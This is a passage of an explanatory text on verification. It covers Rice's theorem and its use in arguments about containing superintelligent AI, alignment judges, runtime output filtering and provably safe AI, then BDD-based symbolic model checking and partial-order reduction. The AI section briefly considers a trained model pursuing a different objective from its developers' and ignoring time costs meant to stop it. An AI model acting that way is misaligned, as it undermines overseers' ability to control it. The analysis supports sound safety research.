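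Real computers have finite memory, which makes every such question decidable in principle, because a search eventually runs out of new states. But n bits of memory allow up to 2ⁿ states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶ for a single kilobyte, so an exhaustive search is impractical for most programs. The obstacle is then the time and memory the search needs, as in the previous section, rather than undecidability. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) reports a proof, from ongoing work, that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete.

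### What a verifier can give up

A useful verifier has to do without at least one of the things that an ideal one would offer.

| What the verifier gives up | What it does | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | Runs the controller on more and more reports for more and more steps until *force_close* appears | It may run for ever on a safe controller |
| Freedom from false alarms | Rejects any controller whose code contains a path to *force_close*, even if no run can take it | It rejects some safe controllers |
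| Freedom from missed errors | Tries a million reports and accepts the controller if none of them leads to *force_close* | It accepts some unsafe controllers |
| Full automation | Checks a proof that a person supplies | Someone has to find the proof |
| Generality of the input | Accepts only programs with a fixed, small memory and searches all their states | Programmers have to work within the restriction |

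The University of Scranton's *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18* define a recognition method as a procedure that may run for ever when the answer is "no", and a decision method as one that always stops. Violations of a safety property have a recognition method, since a single bad run proves a violation. Safety itself has no recognition method in general. If it did, a checker could run both methods side by side and always get an answer.

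False alarms are often the easiest concession to tolerate. A controller might contain the line "if x² is negative, return *force_close*", where x is an ordinary integer with no size limit. A simple verifier rejects the controller, and the programmer deletes the line, which had no effect. But a verifier that rejects every program also never misses an error and always stops, so a verifier should also be judged by how many useful programs it accepts. Practical tools, such as the one for Windows device drivers, combine several of these concessions.

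### Predicting harm before a machine acts

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies Rice's theorem to a machine far more intelligent than any human. The machine runs a program R on a description D of the state of the world, then acts on the world according to the output R(D). R must be able to simulate any Turing machine. The machine is *containable* if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise.

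Such a strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running R on D will harm humans. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no such function exists. Their proof uses a program that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then calls a procedure named HarmHumans, so it does harm exactly when T halts on I. The program differs from controller Q only in its last line.

The proof shows that no function can sort *all* programs into harmful and harmless ones. To apply this to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R and D are arbitrarily complex, so that D can include any input to a universal Turing machine, and that R's language contains HarmHumans. But the ability to simulate any program does not by itself make harm undecidable. A warehouse controller could include an interpreter that runs arbitrary programs and shows the results on a screen. No algorithm can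 decide for every such program whether it will stop. But if the interpreter has no connection to the doors, an engineer can prove that none of these programs will close a door on the robot.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to conclude that any sufficiently expressive formal AI system will behave in undecidable ways. The same gap weakens this argument. Some questions about such a system are undecidable, but they may not include the questions that matter for safety.

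*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that developers are interested in particular programs and could engineer an AI not to execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate a version of this reply and argue that restricted programs are no use, because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a Turing-complete language (one that can express any algorithm), powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. But a program in such a language can still be easy to verify, like CSER's example of one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. The complexity of the world is a more serious problem, and CSER accepts that the consequences of running a complex program may be very hard to predict in practice. That difficulty would exist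 even if the halting problem were decidable.

The definition of containment is also very strict, since the strategy has to allow every harmless action. A strategy that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless would fail this definition but still prevent the harm. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That holds for a checker that must always answer "yes" or "no". A checker that may also answer "don't know" can avoid errors altogether, though it will leave some programs undecided. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, therefore claims much more than the theorem supports.

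### Requiring the machine to halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) conclude from Rice's theorem that developers should build AI systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. They treat an AI model as a program that turns an input i into an output o. A computable function called the judge accepts or rejects each pair (i, o). The judge rejects at least one pair and accepts at least one output for every input. A model is *aligned* if the judge accepts its output on every input.

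By Rice's theorem, no verifier can decide alignment for every model. Melo and colleagues also describe how to construct, for any proposed verifier, a model that it cannot classify correctly. The model runs the verifier on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model produces an output the judge rejects, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only acceptable outputs.

Melo and colleagues' remedy is to use only models that are certain to halt. A feed-forward neural network qualifies because it carries out a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. If its input has L bits, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and pass each output to the judge. Alignment is then decidable, though they acknowledge that it is intractable. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits, which gives about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs.

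A guarantee of halting does not in general make alignment and other non-trivial properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues go further and claim that it does. The controller that runs P for n steps always halts, but whether it ever outputs *force_close* is still undecidable. The neural network can be checked exhaustively because it both halts and has only finitely many possible inputs.

Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding method, running the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with one the judge accepts. In the warehouse, the judge could reject "close door 2" whenever the robot is in that doorway, and the system would use "do nothing" instead. The method works for any network that halts, including one nobody understands. It depends entirely on having a judge that is correct and fast enough, and Melo and colleagues consider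 defining the judge the main practical difficulty.

Loops are a further problem because an AI agent calls a language model repeatedly, and nothing in the model guarantees that the agent ever stops. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that results from a sequence of acceptable outputs. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. This makes the agent's behaviour finite if each observation is finite too, but the number of cases grows quickly. An agent that receives 10 bits per step for 100 steps can receive 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of observations, and doubling the number of steps squares that number. Melo and colleagues mention 2⁸⁰ as a tractable limit. Checking that many cases at a billion per second would take about 38 million years, so even this limit is too high to be practical without a method that covers many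 cases at once.

Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a utility function U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. This is weaker than a counter outside the model, which stops the model regardless of its objective. Their paper starts from the worry that a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its developers specified, and such a model might also ignore the cost of time.

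### A program that consults its own verifier

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider systems that can answer "don't know". They call a system *safe* if it never makes a false claim, and *trusted* if people assume it is safe. A system is an *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a task, the system can also solve it with nonzero probability. They prove that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI.

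In the simplest version, a system A has to decide whether programs always stop, and A itself is deterministic and always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs that G always stops, G runs forever. Otherwise G stops at once. If A is safe, meaning that it never outputs a false claim, it cannot output that G always stops, because G would then run forever. G therefore always stops. A human who assumes that A is safe can prove this in a few lines, but A cannot give this answer.

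Similar results hold for planning and for reachability in finite graphs. In the finite case, the obstacle is running time rather than undecidability. For any time limit T, a program can run A to predict whether the program itself will stop within T steps, and stop only if A outputs that it will not. If A is safe, the program does not stop within T steps, but A needs almost T steps before it could output that answer. With T = 10¹⁸ and a billion steps per second, that is about 32 years for a question that the human settles with a short proof. The problem remains even if A is allowed some error. If A always stops and its stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but A always abstains on it.

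The human's advantage is smaller than it seems, because the short proof shows only that G stops *if A is safe*, and A could state the same conditional claim. What A cannot give is the unconditional verdict that the task requires. A person would be in the same position with a program that runs for ever if that person certifies that it stops. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their results concern the worst case and that they do not aim to show that human reasoning is superior in general.

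Rice's theorem matters little for a system designed to be checked, as long as the system cannot run its own verifier. A door controller with a few bits of memory, for example, has too little memory to run one. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that such self-reference may be less far-fetched for programs that call general-purpose AI systems.

### Systems designed for verification

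Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have proposed that AI systems should come with proofs of safety. Omohundro answers arguments from the halting problem by pointing out that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. In terms of the table above, he gives up generality of the input. For software that people write, this fully answers Rice's theorem. A programmer who knows why a loop works can write down the reason, and a verifier can check it. If the reason is too hard to check, the programmer can rewrite the loop.

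The answer is less complete for learned systems. Training may set billions of numbers in a neural network, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason that could be used in a proof. Developers do choose the architecture, and they can give the network a fixed size and fixed inputs, which makes questions about a single pass through it decidable. But this does not guarantee that the answers can be computed quickly or that they will show the network to be safe.

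Engineers can also design the components around a learned system so that a safety proof doesn't depend on how the learned system works. For example, if a simple interlock closes a door only when the doorway is clear, they can prove that no door ever closes on the robot, whatever commands the learned planner sends. The proof still holds after the planner is retrained. This approach suits safety properties that an interlock can enforce one step at a time. It cannot guarantee a liveness property such as the delivery of parcel 3, because the planner may never send the right commands.

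Omohundro also wants untrusted AI systems to produce designs and programs together with proofs, which a small trusted checker examines. The checker can reject everything that comes without a valid proof, so it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Finding the proof is the hard part, and the AI system has to do it. It may fail to find one for a safe design, and if NP differs from PSPACE, some safe systems have no short proof. But a designer can often choose a different design that is easier to prove safe.

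Verification requires a formal statement of what the system must not do. "Never harms anyone" is harder to state formally than "never closes a door on the robot." Young uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. This problem is separate from Rice's theorem, and a perfect verifier would not solve it.

Omohundro's reply is weakest for agents that write new code and run it. Even if developers designed the original agent for verification, the code it writes later can be an arbitrary program. His argument still applies if the agent can run only code that has passed the proof checker. Without that restriction, verifying the agent means verifying any program it might write, which Rice showed to be undecidable in general.

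## A processor pipeline with 10^20 states: symbolic model checking

A processor has a finite number of states because its memory is fixed, but even a small design has far too many to list in a table. In 1990 a group from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford reported that they had checked models with more than 10²⁰ states. The journal version, *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992), put the limit of explicit-state search in the literature at about 10⁸ reachable states. The group's program stored sets of states as compressed graphs, called binary decision diagrams, and calculated with those graphs instead of listing the states one by one.

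### Sets of states as graphs

A state of the one-robot warehouse fits in 35 bits. A set of states therefore corresponds to a Boolean function of 35 variables that is true for exactly the states in the set. Such a function can be simple even when the set is huge. "Door 3 is closed" depends on a single variable, but it is true in 1.28 billion of the warehouse's 2.56 billion states.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a Boolean function as a graph. Each internal node tests one variable and has two outgoing edges, one for false and one for true. To find out whether a state is in the set that the function represents, a program starts at the top node and follows the edges that match the state until it reaches a terminal node, 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes". Every path tests the variables in the same order.

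Without compression, the graph would be a tree with up to 2ⁿ leaves for n variables. The program shrinks it by keeping only one copy of identical parts and redirecting edges to that copy. It also removes any node whose two edges lead to the same place, since the test there makes no difference. Bryant proved in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) that for a given variable order, each function has exactly one fully reduced graph, which is also the smallest. Two sets are therefore equal if and only if their BDDs are identical, and a set is empty if its BDD is just the terminal 0.

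Bryant also showed how to combine two BDDs, for example to get the union or intersection of two sets. The algorithm goes down both graphs together, one variable at a time, and records its result for each pair of nodes so that it never works out the same pair twice. The number of pairs is at most the product of the two graph sizes. The running time therefore depends on the number of nodes, so a set of a trillion states can be handled quickly if its BDD is small.

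### Eight nodes or sixteen

The size of a BDD can depend heavily on the variable order. Suppose a warehouse has three doors and several robots. Let aᵢ mean that door i is closed and bᵢ that a robot stands in its doorway. The bad states are those in which

(a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ b₂) ∨ (a₃ ∧ b₃)

is true. This covers 37 of the 64 combinations of the six variables.

A good order is a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, b₃. If a₁ is false, door 1 is open and cannot cause a violation, so the "false" edge goes directly to a₂. If a₁ is true, the next node tests b₁. Its "true" edge leads to terminal 1, and its "false" edge also goes to a₂. Each door needs two nodes, so the diagram has six nodes, or eight with the terminals.

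The order a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂, b₃ is much worse:

| Variable order | Nodes for each variable in turn | Terminals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, b₃ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 8 |
| a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂, b₃ | 1, 2, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 16 |

Bryant explains the difference by comparing a BDD to a machine that reads the variables one at a time and has limited memory. With the good order, the machine has to store only whether it has already found a violation and whether the current door is closed. With the bad order, it reads the state of all three doors before reading anything about the robots, so it has to store which of the eight combinations it read. Each combination needs its own node in the graph. Four lead to a test of b₁, two to a test of b₂ and one to a test of b₃, while the combination with all doors open leads directly to 0.

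For n doors, the good order needs 2n + 2 nodes and the bad order needs 2ⁿ⁺¹. With 20 doors, the counts are 42 and 2,097,152. The 42-node graph represents about 1.1 trillion combinations.

Finding the best variable order is a hard problem, which Bryant classes as coNP-complete. In his experience, though, someone who understands the system can usually choose an adequate order without much difficulty. A common approach is to keep variables that affect each other close together.

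### Reaching all states at once

Another BDD represents the allowed steps. It has two copies of every variable, x for the current state and x′ for the next, and its function R(x, x′) is true if the system can go from x to x′ in one step. For the action "door 2 closes", R requires door 2 to be open in x and closed in x′, and everything else to be the same in both. Variable order also matters here. The condition that 30 variables stay the same has a small BDD if each variable is next to its copy, and an enormous one if all the copies come last.

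Given a set of states S, the program finds all their successors with the formula

Next(S)(x′) = ∃x (S(x) ∧ R(x, x′)).

A state x′ is in the result if some state x in S has a step to it. To remove a variable v with "there exists", the program sets v to false in one copy of the function and to true in another, then joins the two copies with "or". It does this for every variable in x and then renames x′ back to x. *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory* (2025) presents a single BDD operation that performs the whole calculation. The operation is the same whether S contains one state or a billion.

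The reachable states are the smallest set that contains the start states and all successors of its own members. Adding the start states to the set and taking successors again leaves it unchanged, so mathematicians call it a *fixed point*. The program begins with the start states, adds all their successors, then adds the successors of the new set, and stops when a round changes nothing. In the repaired door model, where the door closes only if the doorway is clear, this takes five rounds:

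| Round | States added | Number of states in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, closed) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, open) | 2 |
| 2 | (2, open) | 3 |
| 3 | (3, open) | 4 |
| 4 | (3, closed) | 5 |
| 5 | none | 5 |

The bad state (2, closed) is not in the final set, so the model is safe. Each round adds only one state in this small model, but in a large system a round can add billions. The BDD can also shrink as the set grows. After round 1, for example, the set consists of all states with the robot at position 1, so the BDD no longer needs a node for the door variable.

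The program checks other properties in a similar way, sometimes by removing states instead of adding them. To find the states from which the robot can avoid position 3 forever, it starts with all states in which the robot is at position 1 or 2, then repeatedly removes any state with no successor left in the set. In the repaired model it removes none, because at position 1 the door can open or close, a robot in the open doorway can go back to position 1, and in the unreachable state (2, closed) the door can open. The start state is in the set, so this method also shows that the robot may never reach position 3.

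Burch and colleagues wrote these calculations in a version of the mu-calculus, which let one algorithm handle many kinds of verification, including LTL model checking. The automaton for an LTL formula can have exponentially many states, but the program represents them with one extra variable for each "next" and "until" in the formula.

### Four registers and up to 12 bits

Burch and colleagues tested the method on simple processor pipelines. A pipeline starts a new instruction in every clock cycle while earlier ones are still in progress. In their three-stage design, each instruction read two numbers from a file of four registers, combined them in the arithmetic unit, and wrote the result back to a register. A bypass sent each result directly to the next instruction when needed. A signal named STALL indicated that no instruction was available.

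One requirement was that an exclusive-or instruction computes the right result. (The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.) The instruction's result reaches the register file three cycles later. By the second cycle, the preceding instructions have written their results, so the operands should be the values in the registers at that point. For an instruction that combines registers a and b and stores the result in c, the requirement is that in every reachable state without a stall,

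(register c in 3 cycles) = (register a in 2 cycles) ⊕ (register b in 2 cycles).

The specification was written in CTL, a branching-time logic that cannot refer directly to a register's contents three cycles from now, because these might depend on which future occurs. The checker therefore first confirmed that all possible futures agree on the contents of the registers two and three cycles ahead. A further requirement is that the other registers do not change, and that no register changes during a stall.

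The tested pipelines had registers from 1 to 12 bits wide and arithmetic units that could do exclusive-or, addition or both. The 12-bit pipeline has about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. A table with 13 bytes per state would take about 2 × 10³⁰ bytes. The 8-bit exclusive-or pipeline needed a BDD of 42,000 nodes for its transition relation, and verification took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60, a 1980s workstation.

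Adding one bit to each of the four registers multiplies their possible contents by 16. Yet beyond the smallest widths, the transition relation's BDD grew only linearly with register width, and verification time grew polynomially. Adding an exclusive-or instruction to the addition pipeline roughly doubled the number of BDD nodes, and in general the BDD grew linearly with the number of instructions.

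### Carrying one bit to the next column

The BDDs stayed small because Burch and colleagues grouped the variables by bit position, from lowest to highest. Exclusive-or treats each position separately, and addition passes only one carry bit to the next. A machine that reads the variables in this order needs to store only the carry and a fixed number of control bits between groups, however wide the registers are. Each group therefore adds about the same number of nodes.

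Multiplication has no such order. In the example with the doors, each a is paired with only one b, so the two can be placed next to each other. But when a circuit multiplies two numbers, it combines every bit of one with every bit of the other. A barrel shifter, which shifts a number by a variable distance in one step, has a similar problem because a bit can end up in many different positions. Burch and colleagues warned that if the arithmetic unit could do either operation, the BDD "would quickly become unmanageable."

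The pipelines were a favourable test because they were simple and highly regular. McMillan (1992), one of the group, applied the method to a less regular system in his doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Model Checking*. He checked the protocol that keeps copies of data consistent in a commercial multiprocessor made by Encore, and found subtle errors that depended on complex sequences of events and that random simulation would have been very unlikely to reveal. He also identified a class of circuits, defined by their structure, whose transition relations always have BDDs of polynomial size, although the number of states is exponential.

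A small transition relation does not guarantee a small BDD for the reachable states. *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* (Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf, 2010) cites a related result for formulas with bounded treewidth, which roughly means that their variables are connected in a nearly tree-like way. These formulas have BDDs of polynomial size, but the property that keeps the BDDs small can disappear when a model checker removes variables by existential quantification, which it does in every round.

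### Sets with no small BDD

Most sets of states have no small BDD. The 35 bits of a warehouse state have about 34 billion combinations, so there are 2 to the power of about 34 billion possible sets. A gigabyte of memory can represent at most 2 to the power of about 8 billion different graphs, so almost none of the sets can have a BDD that fits. The same is true of any other way of storing sets. But the sets that arise in verification are not typical, because they come from designs with short descriptions. The more relevant question is whether some short descriptions also lead to large BDDs.

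Some functions need exponentially large BDDs under every variable order, and multiplication is the standard example. In 1986 Bryant proved that for any order, at least one output bit of an n-bit multiplier needs a BDD with at least 2^(n/8) nodes. In *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions*, Bryant (1991) proved that the number of nodes for the middle output bit grows at least in proportion to 1.09ⁿ, again for every order.

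These bounds are exponential but too low to explain the difficulty at ordinary word sizes. For n = 64, the 1986 bound is only 256 nodes. Actual BDDs are much larger. Bryant needed at most 5,000 nodes per output for multipliers of up to 8 bits, but more than 100,000 for some outputs of multipliers beyond 10 bits. He suspected that the true lower bound was far higher than the one he had proved.

Ferrara and colleagues proved a more general result in 2010. For systems made of components, the set of start states consistent with a given temporal formula sometimes has no BDD of polynomial size, whatever the variable order or kind of BDD. The proof assumes, as most complexity theorists believe, that PSPACE is not contained in Σ₂ᵖ or Π₂ᵖ, two classes slightly above NP and coNP. A problem in Σ₂ᵖ involves deciding whether there is some x such that a quickly checkable condition holds for every y, and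 Π₂ᵖ reverses the order of "some" and "every".

Ferrara and colleagues show that answering questions about a start state remains PSPACE-hard even after unlimited time spent preparing for a particular system and formula, as long as the result of that preparation has polynomial size. A polynomial-size BDD would be such a result, and a program could use it to answer each question in polynomial time by following one path. If such a BDD always existed, PSPACE would therefore be contained in the two smaller classes.

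The same reasoning applies to any data structure that allows fast lookup, so replacing BDDs with another such structure cannot avoid the problem in every case. Preparing a polynomial-size version of a warehouse model once and reusing it for many properties cannot avoid the worst case either. A result this broad requires some assumption, because if P equalled PSPACE, a polynomial-size data structure with fast lookup would always exist. Bryant's bounds require no assumption, but they apply only to one type of BDD and to multiplication.

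### Squaring the transition relation

Even with small BDDs, a search can take too many rounds. Each round adds only the states one step further away, so the number of rounds depends on the distance from the start to the farthest reachable state. A 100-bit counter that starts at zero has a simple transition relation but needs about 10³⁰ rounds to reach its last value.

*Iterative squaring* reduces this to about 100. It begins with the relation R, which connects states one step apart, and calculates

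T₀ = R

Tᵢ₊₁(x, y) = R(x, y) ∨ ∃w (Tᵢ(x, w) ∧ Tᵢ(w, y)).

T₁ connects x to y if y is at most two steps away, because w can be a state halfway between them. T₂ covers up to four steps, and Tᵢ up to 2ⁱ. The number of rounds is therefore only the logarithm of the length of the longest shortest path. Savitch's algorithm also looks for a midpoint w, but saves memory by trying the midpoints one at a time. Iterative squaring covers all of them at once and has to store the result.

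Once the relation stops changing, the program can use it to find every state reachable from the start. It can also find cycles, since a state is on a cycle if the final relation connects it to itself. Burch and colleagues use this to check properties of infinite runs.

The method works well for a plain counter. Tᵢ means that y is between 1 and 2ⁱ counts ahead of x, and a BDD that tests matching bits of x and y together carries only a little information from one bit to the next. Burch and colleagues found that the BDDs were impractically large in many other systems. The squared relation records, for every pair of states, whether one can reach the other, including states that never occur in any run, whereas a set of reachable states records only which states the system can reach from the start. Burch and colleagues suggest using the ordinary method if the longest shortest path has few steps.

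Iterative squaring cannot run in polynomial time on every system unless P equals PSPACE. It takes at most as many rounds as there are state bits, plus one to confirm that nothing has changed. If all the BDDs also had polynomial size under an order that was easy to find, the method would solve a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time.

### BDDs in current tools

BDDs no longer dominate hardware verification. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that rIC3 won the main safety category in October 2025 by solving 274 of 330 problems. The organisers had removed problems that every entrant could solve within ten seconds. rIC3 relies on SAT solvers, which look for one satisfying assignment without having to build a graph of the whole set. In the liveness category, nuXmv came first with 220 of 264. It descends from SMV, the BDD-based model checker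 that McMillan wrote for his thesis, but it also has SAT-based methods, so its win is not in itself evidence for BDDs.

BDDs remain useful when someone needs every reachable state, not just one violation. The Model Checking Contest, a separate competition for concurrent systems, still had a state-space generation category in June 2026 (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*). *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory* reports a BDD-based reachability analysis of all the models from the 2020 to 2023 contests, run for up to an hour on each with a 12-core machine and 64 gigabytes of memory. The analysis produced BDDs from 124 model instances, which now serve as test data for further work on BDD algorithms.

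*iSMC* (2026) presents a new BDD-based model checker with interactive certification. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a series of partly random questions instead of reading one finished proof. Some safe systems probably have no short written proof of safety, but Adi Shamir showed around 1990 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time with only a tiny chance of error. The tool that answers the questions may still need exponential time.

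## Concurrent processes that rarely interact: partial-order reduction

Three robots each deliver a parcel in their own aisle, in four steps: drive to the shelf, pick up the parcel, drive to the table, put it down. They share nothing, so the twelve steps can happen in 34,650 different orders. At any point each robot has completed between zero and four steps, so there are 5³ = 125 global states. A model checker that follows one order, such as all of the first robot's steps, then the second's, then the third's, visits 13 states and still covers every step of every robot.

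Because the processes rarely interact, partial-order reduction can avoid visiting most of the states. BDDs, by contrast, reduce the memory needed to store a huge set of states.

For n processes with m steps each, there are (nm)! ways to arrange all the steps. Each process must take its own steps in a fixed order, so dividing by m! for each process leaves (nm)!/(m!)ⁿ possible orders. There are (m + 1)ⁿ states, and each order visits nm + 1 of them.

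| Processes | Steps each | Orders | Global states | States on one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 34,650 | 125 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 9,465,511,770 | 729 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 305,540,235,000 | 3,125 | 21 |
| 10 | 4 | about 1.3 × 10³⁴ | 9,765,625 | 41 |

Explicit-state search examines each state once, so its running time depends on the number of states. Many tools for real software are *stateless*, meaning that they run the program itself and keep no table of visited states, because recording a large program's complete memory at every step is impractical. Without reduction, such a tool has to run the program once for every order in which the processes' steps can occur.

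### Independent actions

Flanagan and Godefroid (2005), in *Dynamic partial-order reduction for model checking software*, call two actions *independent* if, in every state, neither can enable or disable the other and, when both are possible, doing them in either order leads to the same state. Two robots driving in separate aisles are independent. "Robot enters doorway 2" and "door 2 closes" are dependent, because closing the door prevents the robot from entering.

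Two reads of the same variable are independent, while two writes to it generally are not. In *An Improvement in Formal Verification*, Holzmann and Peled give the example of sending messages to two different queues, which is independent. Sends to the same queue are not independent, because the first message may fill the queue and the queue preserves the order of the messages.

Two runs are equivalent if swapping neighbouring independent actions turns one into the other. The equivalence classes are called Mazurkiewicz traces. All 34,650 orders of the three deliveries belong to one class. If B and C had to use the same table, and it mattered who used it first, there would be two classes.

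### Postponing actions safely

In each state, a reduced search explores some of the possible actions and postpones the rest. Antti Valmari's stubborn sets, Patrice Godefroid's persistent sets and Doron Peled's ample sets are three closely related ways of choosing which actions to explore.

A set T of actions that are possible in a state s is *persistent* if, as long as the system takes only actions outside T from s onward, none of those actions interacts with an action in T. In the start state of the three deliveries, A's first step forms a persistent set by itself.

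A search that explores only a non-empty persistent set of actions in each state cannot miss a deadlock, a state in which no action is possible. Let T be the persistent set explored in state s. Any run from s to a deadlock must include an action from T, since otherwise the actions in T would still be possible at the end. Every action before the first one from T is independent of it, so moving that first one to the front of the run leads to the same deadlock. The same argument then applies to the next state.

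*Stubborn sets* can also contain actions that are not currently possible, which helps an algorithm trace what might enable them. Under a common definition, the currently possible actions in a stubborn set form a persistent set. Valmari's first definition required the set to include an action that the rest of the system could not disable. *A Detailed Account of The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction* (2020) attributes the name to this requirement, since the set is determined to do something whatever happens outside it.

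*Ample sets* satisfy further conditions, which make the reduction safe for temporal properties as well as deadlocks:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C0 | If any action is possible, the ample set contains at least one |
| C1 | Nothing that depends on an action in the set can happen before some action from the set does |
| C2 | If the set leaves out a possible action, none of its own actions changes the truth of a statement used in the property |
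| C3 | No action is possible somewhere on a cycle of the reduced system but left out in every state of that cycle |

C2 matters if a property mentions more than one robot. Suppose the property requires that B never finish while A is still at its start. The order A, B, C satisfies it, but other orders do not. A's first step and B's last step both affect the property, so the search cannot choose either of them alone while the other is possible. It can let C finish and B take three steps, but then it has to try each of them first. It visits 17 states instead of 13 and finds the violation. Siegel's *Transparent Partial Order Reduction* shows that a weaker form of C2 is enough for statements that occur only negatively in the formula.

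The reduction preserves LTL formulas without the operator "next", as Katoen (2009) notes in *Ample Set Conditions*. Postponing C's steps changes how many steps separate two events in A's and B's deliveries, so a formula with "next" could be true for one ordering and false for the other.

### A patrol that hides a mistake

The three deliveries end, so they have no cycles. Suppose robot A instead patrols a loop of four positions forever, and C's last step puts its parcel on the wrong table. The system then has 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 states.

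In every state, A's next move is independent of everything else and does not affect the property "no parcel is on the wrong table", so choosing only that move satisfies C0, C1 and C2. A search without C3 can therefore choose only A's move every time. After four moves, A is back at its first position, and the search stops because it has already visited this state. It has visited four states and reports that the system is safe, although B and C have never moved.

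This is the *ignoring problem*. *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!* (2015) points out that it can affect safety properties such as mutual exclusion as well as liveness properties.

The model checker SPIN uses a remedy based on depth-first search, which keeps a stack of the states on its current path. If a chosen action leads back to a state on the stack, SPIN also explores another process, or all of them if necessary. In the example, A's fourth move closes the loop, so the search also explores a step by B. A then goes round again, B takes another step, and so on. B and C go through nine combinations of positions along this path, with four positions of A for each, so the search visits 36 of the 100 states, including the one with the misplaced parcel.

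*Local State Space Analysis to Assist Partial Order Reduction* (2020) describes a weaker rule that is enough for safety properties alone. It requires exploring all enabled actions in a state only if all the chosen actions close cycles. Breadth-first search, including the symbolic kind, has no search stack for detecting cycles. *Combining Software and Hardware Verification Techniques* describes an approach that treats any step to a state on the same or an earlier level as possibly closing a cycle. This is safe, but it can cause unnecessary exploration.

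### Reduction in SPIN

Holzmann and Peled's method does most of its calculation before the search. It marks a statement as *safe* if it is independent of every statement in other processes and does not affect the property. During the search, the model checker looks for a process that can take only safe steps and explores it first. Looking up the marks and checking the stack adds almost no time. Earlier methods that calculated everything during the search could be slower than searching without reduction.

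In measurements with SPIN in 1997, partial-order reduction alone more than halved the number of states and the memory needed to check a go-back-n protocol, and cut the running time by about three quarters. This protocol resends messages when an acknowledgement fails to arrive. For a protocol that elects a leader in a ring of processes, the reduced search found at most 108 states and took less than a tenth of a second.

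The cycle condition can eliminate much of the reduction. On a protocol for maintaining a circular linked list, SPIN stored 10,078,500 states with reduction on, while PV, a model checker that handles cycles differently, stored 2,243,483. Strejček's *Partial Order Reduction* gives the size of the reduced system as between 3 and 99 per cent of the original, depending on the system.

### Finding conflicts by running the program

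Marking statements in advance works badly when a program calculates which data to use. Flanagan and Godefroid's example is Indexer, in which each thread (a process that shares memory with the others) puts four messages into a hash table with 128 entries. Each message's position depends on its content. An analysis of the code cannot realistically predict all the positions, so it has to assume that any two insertions may collide, and the reduction cannot prune anything.

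Their *dynamic partial-order reduction* (DPOR) starts by running the program to the end in an arbitrary order and recording which thread accessed what. If two dependent steps could have happened in the other order, it schedules a run in which they do. For example, two processes might share the variables x and y:

- Process 1 sets x = 1, then x = 2.
- Process 2 sets y = 1, then x = 3.

There are six possible orders, and DPOR explores three:

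| Run | Order of steps | Final x | Why DPOR explores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1, x = 2, y = 1, x = 3 | 3 | Arbitrary first run |
| 2 | x = 1, y = 1, x = 3, x = 2 | 2 | Puts x = 3 before x = 2 |
| 3 | y = 1, x = 3, x = 1, x = 2 | 2 | Puts x = 3 before x = 1 |

The other three orders differ only in where y = 1 occurs, and y = 1 conflicts with nothing. In run 1, DPOR considers only the most recent conflict, between x = 2 and x = 3. It discovers the conflict with x = 1 in run 2.

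When the test program Indexer runs with up to 11 threads, no two messages collide, so DPOR needs only one run. With 11 threads making four insertions each, the insertions can occur in about 1.7 × 10³⁹ orders. In a second test, based on how a file system allocates disk blocks, one run was enough for up to 13 threads. Both programs suited the method well. With more threads, conflicts appeared and the search grew.

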